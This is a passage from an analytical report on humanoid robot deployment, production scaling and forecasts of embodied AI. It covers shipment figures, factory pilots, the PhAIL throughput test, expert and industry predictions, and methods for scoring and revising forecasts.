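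IDC found that more than 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, entertainment, research and data collection made up over 60% of shipments, service and guidance about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. TechNode reported a share above 70% for "industrial and commercial applications" in the same six months. Both sets of figures can be right, because paid entertainment, such as a robot dancing at a shopping mall, is also a commercial application.

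Unitree's sales follow the same pattern. Research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. The prospectus, as quoted in Live in the Future's *The World's Most Profitable Humanoid Robot Company* (2026), attributes 50–70% of industry-application revenue to reception and tour-guide work. A robot may be very useful to the researchers who bought it, but these sales are weak evidence about whether robots can take over physical work.

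Counterpoint's figures imply that about 4,000 humanoids (18% of 22,000) went to factories and warehouses in those six months. Many were probably in pilots, in which customers try robots on real work before deciding whether to depend on them. In December 2026, Counterpoint's Ethan Qi still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Qi saw clear large-scale use in theme parks, tourist sites, pharmacies and reception areas.

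Companies don't always distinguish pilots from adoption. Japan Airlines is testing Unitree's G1 for loading baggage and moving cargo at Tokyo's Haneda Airport, in trials that will continue through 2028. Unitree called this a "commercial application", according to China Daily. The pharmacy project of the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan is a clearer case of adoption. IT之家 reports that it has moved from a pilot into the stores' daily operations.

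Even a paying customer may want something other than the robot's work. *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, in The Standard, reports that Chinese regulators have been examining whether robot makers' revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand. A repeat order is better evidence of useful work than a first order, especially from a customer who receives no subsidy and owns no shares in the maker.

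The most useful measure is how many hours robots work without human help, adjusted for their speed. Batteries limit those hours, as most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to 12, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". If all 4,000 of those factory and warehouse robots worked a full shift at half a person's pace and never needed help, they would do the work of 2,000 people, or 1,000 if they worked half a shift.

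AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, has proposed its own measure of output, the "effective work token", according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). The idea is sensible, but the measure is useful for comparing manufacturers only if AgiBot's rivals report it in the same way.

Humanoid counts can also leave out useful robots of other shapes. China made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to 24 часа, compared with about 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the same period. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed job and aren't embodied AI in the usual sense. But a factory that connected its existing arms to a general-purpose model would be adopting embodied AI, and a count of humanoids would not include those arms.

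One workable definition would date adoption to the first quarter in which at least 1,000 robots did paid work for customers with no stake in their makers. Each robot would have to average at least 100 hours a month, with less than one intervention an hour. The thresholds are arbitrary, but these are the right things to measure. Companies rarely publish their robots' hours and interventions, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any quarter would qualify.

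### What the robots are doing

Unitree has shipped thousands of humanoids but has held back from deploying them at scale in factories and homes. Global Times reports that Wang Xingxing said in August 2026 that the company had put robots on car production lines and tried them in its own factories, but that they still weren't efficient enough or able to generalize well enough. According to the prospectus, the robots come with Unitree's own motion-control AI, and some have a language model. As of the end of 2025, however, Unitree had not used its general embodied AI models in its products at scale. Its shipments through 2025 are therefore poor evidence that general-purpose AI controls robots in everyday use.

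Spirit AI, a Chinese start-up, has "tens" of its wheeled Moz1 robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL and the retailer JD.com. This is a pilot-sized deployment. According to Reuters' *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), JD.com is also an investor in Spirit AI. That makes CATL the more convincing customer. The company has a 90% success rate on simple tasks in structured living rooms, but this doesn't show how general the robots' factory work is or how often somebody has to help.

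On one production line, AgiBot's robots separate good products from faulty ones, with a reported success rate of 100%. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and copies took one to two weeks each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Quick copying is valuable to a factory, but the four months suggest that a new job still requires a lot of engineering, whereas a general robot would need little more than instructions.

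Figure's robots have worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In 2025, Figure 02 did a single repetitive task there, inserting sheet-metal parts for welding, and over ten months it supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026) reports that in June 2026 BMW announced a new job for Figure 02's successor, Figure 03. The robot picks unsorted parts out of large containers and arranges them on a trolley for the assembly line, which is more varied work but still narrow.

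The robot did only one step in building the 30,000 cars. BMWBLOG's *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the robot handled its task without incident, but this could mean only that there were no accidents, and people may still have had to help. The article treats the sorting job as a test of whether humanoids should have a permanent place in BMW's logistics. BMW's return for a second, different job is good evidence that the company is interested in humanoids, but it doesn't yet show that BMW depends on them.

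Tesla announced on October 21, 2026 that it had begun making Optimus on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California, but didn't disclose how many it had made. The first robots go to an internal program called Optimus Academy to collect training data before Tesla gives them productive work in its factories, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). They therefore count as robots produced but not yet as robots doing useful work, and human intervention in that work can't be measured until it starts.

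Tesla has missed or postponed earlier targets. It reduced its 2025 goal from 5,000 robots to 2,000, according to DonanımHaber's *Tesla, insansı robotu Optimus için seri üretim bantları kurmaya başladı*. Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped 150 to 500 robots in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), while Counterpoint's estimate works out at just under 800. Both estimates are far below even the reduced goal, though Tesla may have built other robots that never left its laboratories.

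Tesla also aimed to have a line capable of making a million robots a year by the end of 2026. By October, it had installed most of the equipment but still had about 10,000 parts and processes to fine-tune, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Musk now expects to need at least a year, perhaps a little more, to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) puts the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. Forecasters should therefore track how many robots leave the line and who receives them, rather than the line's capacity.

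1X's NEO is meant for homes, where the range of tasks is much wider. Buyers reserved more than 10,000 in five days in October 2025, but the deposit is only $200, so some may not complete the purchase. In April 2026, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at a factory with room to build 10,000 a year. The first robots went to 1X's own laboratory and internal home tests. Mielnik (2026) reported in July that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year, with remote operators controlling it at first.

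### A test with a factory's measurements

*Introducing PhAIL* reports a rare test of robots' throughput and their need for human help. An operator puts items in one bin, and a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to move them to another bin one at a time. The items are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The robot gets 30 seconds per item, so a typical run with eight items lasts up to four minutes. The operator doesn't know which model is running and can stop the robot if it does something unsafe, such as pushing a bin off the table.

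At launch, the PhAIL team tested four robot policies, running each one hundreds of times. The team had trained all four on demonstrations of this task with the same objects used in the test. For comparison, people did the job by hand and by teleoperating the same robot.

| Who or what moved the items | Items per hour | Items moved in time | Time between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | none reported |
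| Person teleoperating the robot | 330 | 100% | none reported |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T N1.6, from NVIDIA | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

The teleoperation result helps separate the limits of the robot from those of the AI. A person operating the robot was about four times slower than a person working by hand, and π0.5 was about five times slower than the person operating the robot. Better AI could therefore make this robot much faster, but matching the speed of a person working by hand would probably also take a better gripper, arm or way of controlling them.

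At this speed, π0.5 would save no labor unless a person could deal with each interruption in less than about 12 seconds. The robot needed help about 15 times an hour. If each interruption took one minute, a person would spend 15 minutes helping it move 64 items, enough time to move about 330 by hand.

Small changes in the setup mattered too. When one bin blocked the outside camera's view of the other, the share of items GR00T moved in time fell by 22 percentage points. The policies did best with spoons, for which they had nearly six hours of training data, and worse with scissors and batteries, for which they had less than half as much. More data probably helped, but spoons may also be easier to grip, and we can't tell from four kinds of object how much of the difference came from the data.

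PhAIL covers one task, and newer models may do much better on it. *Introducing PhAIL* invites developers to submit their own models for testing on the same hardware.

### How fast could production grow?

If somebody built a robot that could do most manual jobs, its software could spread almost instantly, but companies would still have to manufacture the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how long this would take. They put humanoid production at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months, but consider this pace unreliable because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which already have practical uses in inspection and security, was doubling every ten months.

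New factories are the first constraint. They take six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an existing Western car plant takes six to ten months. Tesla was slightly faster in Fremont, where it built the last of the old car models in early May and had begun making robots at low volume by late October.

The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid design that Denain and Rivière analyzed needs six, so current output is enough for 500,000 robots a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, another type. Both figures assume that no other industry uses these parts. Robots with hands as complex as those of Optimus could need three or more times as many reducers. Musk has also mentioned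 limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China. But suppliers can expand, and Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

In their main scenario, useful robots cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is "clearly achievable" and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. For these figures, they assume that ordinary people run the expansion, that capital is plentiful and that robots don't yet help to build more robots.

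*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, drops some of these assumptions. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but the essay tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in about a year if AI supplied abundant intellectual labor. That estimate is for the total number of robots in existence, so it isn't directly comparable with a doubling time for annual production.

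Prices should fall as output rises. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes a 20% drop for each doubling of production, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,700 after ten doublings (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Unitree's average price fell much faster, from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, but part of that drop probably came from selling a smaller robot, the G1, which it introduced in 2024.

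We can estimate when humanoid production would reach a million a year by starting from Counterpoint's count of about 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 64,000. A million is 15.6 times that, or about four doublings, counted from the middle of that quarter, in August 2026.

| Doubling time | Time to a million a year | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years | August 2028 |
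| 9 months | 3 years | August 2029 |
| 12 months | 4 years | August 2030 |
| 18 months | 6 years | August 2032 |
| 24 months | 8 years | August 2034 |

The starting number matters less than the doubling time. If the true rate in August 2026 was twice Counterpoint's figure, each date would be only one doubling time earlier, so the date in the nine-month row would move from August 2029 to November 2028. Even if every other company stopped production, Tesla's goal of 20,000 a week by about the end of 2027 would require industry output to double every four months from its current level.

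Recent growth looks slower than a doubling every six months. Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026 and the third quarter imply a doubling time of about eight months, although two periods are too few to establish a trend. Shipments would need to double only every 15 or 16 months from the third-quarter rate to reach IDC's forecast of 510,000 in 2030. The slower rows of the table become more likely if laboratories and theme parks buy all the robots they want before factories find enough work for them.

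## What experts, companies and forecasters have predicted

Sales forecasters can extrapolate from shipment figures, but forecasts of robots' future abilities rest mostly on judgment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) predicted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of working robots would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In November 2026, the founder of a Chinese start-up expected a breakthrough within about a year. These forecasts are for different events, so both could come true.

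### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do various narrow tasks. The median answers gave a machine an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee by about 2022, and a two-legged robot an even chance of beating the fastest human runners over five kilometers of city streets by about 2028. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could have managed it within a year, even if none chose to try.

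AI Impacts has also run surveys about AI in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, summarizes the 2023 results. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

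These dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time needed for deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. The wording evidently has a large effect on the answers, so either date is a poor basis for forecasting robots.

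### AGI forecasts that leave out physical work

Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, don't require a robot. Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions. The easier one covers only tasks a computer can do by itself, such as taking an exam or playing a video game. The harder one includes assembling a model car. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for such questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the question includes robotics.

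That would put the harder milestone at around 2030. The car is only one of the question's four conditions, so a forecaster's median for the car alone can't be later than this and could be years earlier.

In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the first major milestone is an AI that can do the work of the best programmers, work that doesn't require a body. Robots become important later, when much more capable AI designs them and directs their mass production.

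Someone could forecast disembodied AGI for 2028 and capable household robots for 2038 without contradiction. If a news story compares that person's AGI date with someone else's 2038 date for robots, it may report a ten-year disagreement that doesn't exist.

People also disagree about how soon capable robots would follow AGI. They may follow quickly if AI can soon do most robotics research, but the gap could be much longer if the main obstacle is touch sensors or factory construction.

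### Wang Xingxing's changing dates

In August 2025, Wang expected the "ChatGPT moment" of robotics to come within five years at the latest, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Reports of his speech on August 20, 2026 disagree about his estimate. One put it at a decade, while Global Times put it at two to three years.

Reports of Wang's forecast conflicted because each gave only one end of his range. According to 胡 (2026), in *宇树上市后，王兴兴首场公开演讲谈了具身智能ChatGPT时刻*, a Chinese report published on the day of the speech, Wang said embodied AI's "ChatGPT moment" would ideally take two to three years but could take five to ten. The translation in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article has the same range, with "5 or even 10 years at the slowest".

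Wang, the head of Unitree, changed his forecast at a Shanghai trade fair that opened on October 12, 2026. He now thought humanoid AI's "ChatGPT moment" could come "within a year or two" because of models like GPT-6, and that GPT-7 might completely solve the field's current bottlenecks. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough" (China Daily, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*, 2026).

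The early end of Wang's forecast moved ten months earlier, from August 2028 to October 2027, and the late end moved almost eight years earlier, from August 2036 to October 2028. He had become only slightly more optimistic about the best case, but he no longer allowed for a long delay. Someone who had read only part of his August forecast would misjudge the change, putting it at about a year if they had read "two to three years" and at eight or nine years if they had read "a decade".

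TechRadar's headline, *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, gives only the early end of Wang's range. On October 22, Wang widened the range again, to one to three years, with 2027 as the earliest date, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots' 'ChatGPT moment' could come by 2027* (2026). In November, he again said "one or two years", Dir.bg reports, but this was for solving the "last millimeter" problem, and a robot could solve that and still fail the 80/80 test.

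Wang sells robots, so he benefits if investors and customers expect a breakthrough soon. The day before he mentioned 2027, Unitree warned investors that the humanoid industry was still in the early stages of commercialization and that its technology and demand were uncertain. Unitree's shares were trading at 388 times earnings, about ten times the industry average.

### Other forecasts from the industry

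Several other executives gave dates in 2026. Reuters interviewed Gao Yang, chief scientist of Spirit AI. Mint's *China's humanoid industry chasing 'ChatGPT moment' by 2028* quotes Wang He, founder of Galbot, and Dir.bg quotes Wang Qian, founder of the start-up X Square Robot. Global Times also reports a forecast from the research firm Gartner.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Predicted date |
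|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | January 2026 | fewer than 20 companies have humanoids in production-stage manufacturing and supply-chain work | by 2028 |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | August 2026 | robots pass the 80/80 test | 2028–2029 at best, 2031–2036 at worst |
| Wang He, Galbot | August 2026 | robots do 70–80% of daily chores without training for them | by 2028 |
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | September 2026 | robots respond to a spoken request with reasonable actions | by mid-2027 |
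| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 12–16, 2026 | the "turning point" for embodied AI | 2027–2028 |
| Wang Qian, X Square | November 2026 | a "GPT" moment for embodied AI | about November 2027 |

None of these forecasts came with a probability. Wang Qian said that the breakthrough was "entirely possible" within a year or so, which would still be true if it didn't happen in that time. He also didn't define the breakthrough, so nobody could determine whether it had happened by his date.

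Gao's quoted forecast is weaker than the claim that opens the Reuters article, that robots will be able to complete most general-purpose tasks as soon as 2027. Gao says only that a robot will carry out reasonable actions "to attempt the task". He calls this a "GPT-3.0 milestone", and GPT-3 came out more than two years before ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra arguably met his description with a robot arm the month he made the forecast.

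Gao expects robots to begin useful work in industry within one to two years and in simple commercial services in about two. He considers homes "far harder than both" and gives no date for them. These estimates are compatible with Wang Xingxing's August range, although "mid-2027" sounds much more optimistic.

Wang Dong, a co-founder of the chip maker Moore Threads, was more doubtful. In November, he said embodied AI was still behind expectations because data was scarce and hardware expensive. He also gave no date. His company wants to sell robot makers an alternative to Nvidia's expensive chips, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the cost of hardware, but many researchers share his concern about data.

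### OpenAI's forecast by action

A company also reveals what it expects by how it assigns its staff. OpenAI has closed a robotics team twice, first in October 2020, a year after that team's robotic hand solved a Rubik's Cube. *Bye Bye Bots* reports that a co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, blamed a lack of data. OpenAI also reasoned that it could reach general AI faster without robots, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*.

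The closure was in effect a forecast that work on general AI would produce results sooner than work on robots. Astra's results in 2026 partly support that forecast, since a general model outscored specialized policies in simulation. They don't show that closing the team was the best decision for robotics, because nobody knows what the team would have achieved in six more years.

OpenAI later formed a new team, but in November 2026 it confirmed to Shao that it had disbanded this one too. The researchers joined its main research team, and the applied robotics and hardware staff joined its larger Applied organization. OpenAI said that at the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build robotics on video models such as Sora, which need some understanding of the physical world to produce realistic scenes. The company changed its mind within the year, after Astra and other general models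 showed that they could control robots directly.

Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". This view implies that advances in general models will improve robots more than a separate robotics program would.

OpenAI may also have disbanded its robotics team to save money. It reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to abandon "side quests". It had already dropped Sora. 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, reports that robotics accounted for 15 of the company's more than 800 open jobs, or less than 2%. That fits a company trying to save money, but it also fits one that expects its general models to run robots and so doesn't need many roboticists. It would be more informative to know how many of the reassigned researchers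 are still working on robots a year later.

OpenAI is also developing its own humanoid, which Altman aims to show publicly for the first time in 2027. This target is a poor guide to when robots will be capable, since a robot that can only walk and wave would meet it. OpenAI could also miss the target because of problems with motors or hands rather than AI.

Specialized robotics companies dispute that general models will replace theirs. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, said that such companies already have robots in factories and other real workplaces, which give them experience and data that AI laboratories lack, according to Infobae. Generalist's Pete Florence thought it was unclear whether any current model would dominate robotics in the long run. Both have a commercial interest in the question, but Shi, who doesn't speak for a robot maker, also expects small specialized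 models to remain useful on board robots.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks has founded several robot companies, including one that has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he mainly criticizes Figure's and Tesla's announced plans to teach humanoids mostly from video of people using their hands. He argues that this can't work well because video doesn't record touch.

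A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, drops a match and takes about four times as long.

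Learning from enormous amounts of data has already worked for speech, images and text, but Brooks argues that engineers first had to put each kind of data into a suitable form, drawing on long experience of recording and transmitting it for people. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.

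He also thinks that researchers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical policy maps what the robot senses directly to its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concluded in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

The match experiment supports a weaker claim than this. With numb fingertips, the woman was much slower and less reliable, but she still lit the match, though she could feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. Physical Intelligence's camera-guided robots have also done some of Holson's chores without touch, but they succeeded too rarely for most practical work, so Brooks may still be right about profitable use.

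Figure's Helix 2.5 did far better than the version that hadn't trained on recordings of people, which is good evidence that such recordings help robots learn. But Brooks had already accepted that robots could learn to fold towels, which mainly requires pinching and a precision of one to three centimeters. Figure's towel test allowed the corners to be an inch apart, which is within that range. None of Figure's three chores required the kind of finger control needed to light a match.

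Brooks also worries about safety. Full-sized humanoids use powerful motors to correct each stumble, and they can injure anyone nearby if they fall. A better language model wouldn't change that by making the robot lighter. Makers describe elder care as one of their main markets, but elderly people need physical support, which a robot can't provide if it can't safely touch them.

His forecast that dexterity will remain "pathetic" is hard to score because he allows that it may improve markedly by 2036, and because a robot with clumsy hands could still pass the 80/80 test by working slowly. His prediction about profitable humanoids conflicts much more clearly with the industry's forecasts, and company accounts and sales figures could settle it.

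### Goldberg's argument about data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is also affiliated with Ambi Robotics, thinks the main problem is a lack of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) argues that robots have far less data to learn from than language models do. According to the abstract of a talk he gave at NYU, the words and images used to train a large vision-language model amount to about 100,000 years when converted into time.

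By that measure, even the largest robot companies have very little data. GEN-1's half a million hours of recordings come to 57 years. Spirit AI has about 1,000 contractors recording their movements at home and in factories. If each records 2,000 hours a year, together they produce about 228 years of data annually and would need more than four centuries to reach 100,000 years of data.

Goldberg favors collecting data from robots as they do paid work. A million robots working 2,000 hours a year would produce 100,000 years of data in about five months. But customers will only pay for robots that are already useful, so he recommends combining AI with conventional engineering to get robots into service. If he is right, customers have to adopt fairly narrow robots before robots can gain general ability, whereas most forecasts of a "ChatGPT moment" assume that general ability comes first.

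He also presents the opposing argument in the abstract of a 2025 talk at the University of Pennsylvania. In his essay on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton points out that methods relying on data and computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect this approach to produce humanoid butlers and factory workers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Leading roboticists are divided over whether to collect more data or rely on engineering.

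Results from general models suggest that robots may not need 100,000 years of their own data. Astra could already recognize scissors and work out which tile completes an equation because of its other training. Pikus and colleagues had a general model practice only 40 simple simulated tasks, and it then matched Astra with a real arm. The relevant gap may therefore be limited to contact and fine movement, where general models are still weakest. Closing that gap could still take years, but the 100,000-year figure is a poor guide to how many.

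Goldberg argues that robots will gain skills more slowly than chatbots gained language, but he gives no date, so a breakthrough in a few years wouldn't necessarily prove him wrong.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts about general-purpose robots haven't come due, so there is little evidence about which forecasters are accurate. The 2016 survey has one of the longer track records. By February 2023, the researchers' probabilities implied that about nine of its narrow tasks should have become feasible, and about ten had. A few of these were judgment calls, such as whether AI could write a good high-school essay.

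The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts by averaging the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had put every task 1.5 times further into the future (0.26) or correspondingly sooner (0.29). They were therefore only modestly accurate, but they didn't consistently expect progress too early or too late.

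The researchers' good overall result came mostly from their software forecasts. Laundry folding was still unsolved in early 2023, a year after their median date. By late 2026, Sunday and Gobano had both reported that their machines folded laundry reliably, but neither company's results show that a robot can match a store employee in both quality and speed. The researchers were probably at least four years too optimistic, unless a laboratory could have done it earlier but didn't try. Their date of about 2028 for the five-kilometer race may be too late, since a humanoid has already beaten the human record over 100 meters.

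Brooks has reviewed his own forecasts every January since making them in 2018. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year, which is safe because such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens sooner. Somebody who had said "no earlier than 2100" about everything would have a nearly perfect record. Brooks's forecasts are bolder, but they still give better evidence of whether he was too pessimistic than of whether he was too optimistic.

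Brooks says he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He had expected an AI system that could hold a long conversation, remember its context and avoid repetitive patterns to be in use by 2025, but in January 2026 he still thought the memory was missing. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored two robot predictions as correct 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot in regular use would help elderly people with several physical tasks or carry packages from a vehicle into a house. He is probably right about both, but he did not need to score them early, shortly before Astra's results changed many people's expectations.

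His remaining robot forecasts will be more informative. He expects dexterous hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. He expects a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, to be available as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He warned in 2026 that these dates might be too soon, because nobody had demonstrated this kind of navigation in a laboratory.

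Robot makers have usually been too optimistic about production. The clearest case is Tesla, which fell far short of its 2025 target for Optimus. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière consider it clearly achievable for the whole world to be producing 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030.

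| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2016: about nine narrow tasks feasible by February 2023 | about ten | almost none |
| AI researchers in 2016: laundry at a store employee's standard and speed by about 2022 | not demonstrated | too early |
| Brooks in 2018: no robot in regular use carries packages from vehicle to house before 2028 | none, by his own scoring | none so far |
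| Tesla: 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | fewer than 800 shipped, by outside estimates | much too early |
| Holson in 2025: his hardest chores would take a year or more | a robot did 11 of the 15 chores within months | too late |
| Wang Xingxing in 2025: "ChatGPT moment" within five years | open until August 2030 | not yet known |

In this small sample, people expected large numbers of robots too early, but sometimes expected a first success too late. A plausible reason is that a better model can quickly produce a first success, while selling thousands of robots also requires parts, factories and a low failure rate. The 80/80 test falls between the two because it requires a robot to work reliably in many unfamiliar places, but doesn't require mass production. Wang's October forecast of one to two years is therefore more likely to be too early than too late.

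## Making a forecast and revising it after an announcement

Wang Xingxing gave dates for his "ChatGPT moment" but no probabilities, so nobody can score his forecasts properly. The household-chore criteria proposed earlier allow a more exact question: will an independent tester publish a passing result by December 31, 2028?

The answer will be yes only if a developer builds a good enough robot, a tester organizes a trial, and the robot passes. A robot that completes 90% of its chores has only about a 65% chance of passing in 28 of 30 homes. Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 56%, even though Figure had trained it for all three of its chores.

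The trial also takes time. Ten chores that each take a person up to ten minutes could take a robot working at a tenth of human speed almost 17 hours per home, or about 500 hours for 30 homes. Before that, the tester has to write the chores and recruit households. A robot that fails can't enter again for six months. A robot that becomes good enough in the autumn of 2028 would probably miss the deadline.

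A forecaster can start from how similar promises turned out, from a measured trend or from a list of remaining obstacles. Each method can produce a badly wrong forecast, so it is worth trying all three and asking why the answers differ.

### Base rates from earlier promises

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. A common formula for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives an estimated base rate of (0 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 5%.

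The 18 failures are weaker evidence than they look because they all concern one technology, and one shared mistake about its difficulty could explain most of them. Brooks also uses the list to show how strong the hype was, so it may not be a fair sample of technology forecasts.

His own record includes a partial counterexample. In 2018, he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pickup and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it as fully driverless, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

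The base rate depends heavily on which past cases a forecaster chooses. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and almost 40 years later Waymo has a license for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. But a home trial needs only one capable robot and at most a few dozen households, so commercial rollouts are probably too pessimistic a comparison. A robot completed most of Holson's chores within months, but each required only one success on video, so they are too optimistic a comparison.

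### Extending a measured trend

A forecaster can learn little from a pair of results, as two sets of robot scores from 2026 show. Berman and colleagues combined their tests of different robot bodies and control methods into one score, which was 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. On Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, according to Laurente-Ticong.

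The table extends each pair by one more step of the same size. "Size" could mean the points gained, the percentage increase, or the increase in the odds, which are the score divided by the points missing from a perfect score.

| Series | Earlier model | Later model | Next, same points | Next, same percentage | Next, same change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's composite (0 to 1) | 0.115 | 0.389 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
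| Artificial Analysis's humanoid test (0 to 100) | 46.1 | 71.0 | 95.9 | 109.3 | 87.5 |

The percentage method gives impossible scores, but two points can't show which of the other methods is right. A line fits any two points exactly, so they also can't show how far results usually stray from it. A forecaster needs results from at least four or five models, tested in the same way, before reading much into the pattern.

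The models between the two endpoints also matter. In Anthropic's separate navigation tests, Claude's scores jumped between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, barely changed through Opus 4.7, and jumped again with Mythos Preview. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat period would have expected almost no progress, and one who extrapolated just after a jump would have expected far too much.

Artificial Analysis tested nine models on the same tasks, so its results at least show that the recent gains weren't limited to Astra. OpenAI's Sol rose from 33.1 to 53.7 between versions 6.1 and 6.2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 29.1 to 57.5 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But an average can rise while an important gap remains, and if the ten tasks count equally, a model could score 90 without ever getting laundry into the machine. Artificial Analysis (2026) also calls the test a research preview, and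 if it changes the tasks, later scores won't be comparable with these.

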